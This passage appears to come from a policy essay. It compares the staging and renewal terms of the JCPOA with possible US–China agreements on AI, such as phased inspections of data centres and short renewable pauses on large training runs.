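**Simultaneous or staged steps.** A different order of steps would not have changed any president's decision to withdraw, but it would have changed how much the other side had already given up. Iran drew this conclusion and in 2026 demanded that the United States act first. In AI, the two governments could move together, for example by each placing another tenth of its largest data centres under inspection every three months. If the United States stopped after the second stage, its rival would have exposed only a fifth of its own. Stages do less to protect secrets, because a country cannot take back what inspectors have already learned.

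A short, renewable pledge doesn't have to survive a change of president. In Shenzhen Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". Taken literally, that supports an agreement that expires before his term ends in January 2029. The two countries already handle their trade truce this way, and the next deadline for extending it is 10 January 2027.

The JCPOA left Iran exposed because the American sanctions waivers needed renewal every few months, while several of Iran's limits ran for a decade or more. If Iran's limits had been equally short-term, it would have kept more of its uranium and centrifuges and lost less when Trump refused to renew the waivers. But it would also have received less in return, since a short pause in enrichment was worth less to the United States than a decade of limits.

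An AI pledge would involve the same trade-off. A one-year pause on the largest training runs would require little trust, and each government could judge the other's conduct before renewing it. But both would keep buying chips in case the other refused to renew, and companies could have much more computing power when the pause ended than when it began. If the danger comes from systems that somebody could build soon after a pause ends, a series of short pledges protects people only as long as both governments keep renewing them.
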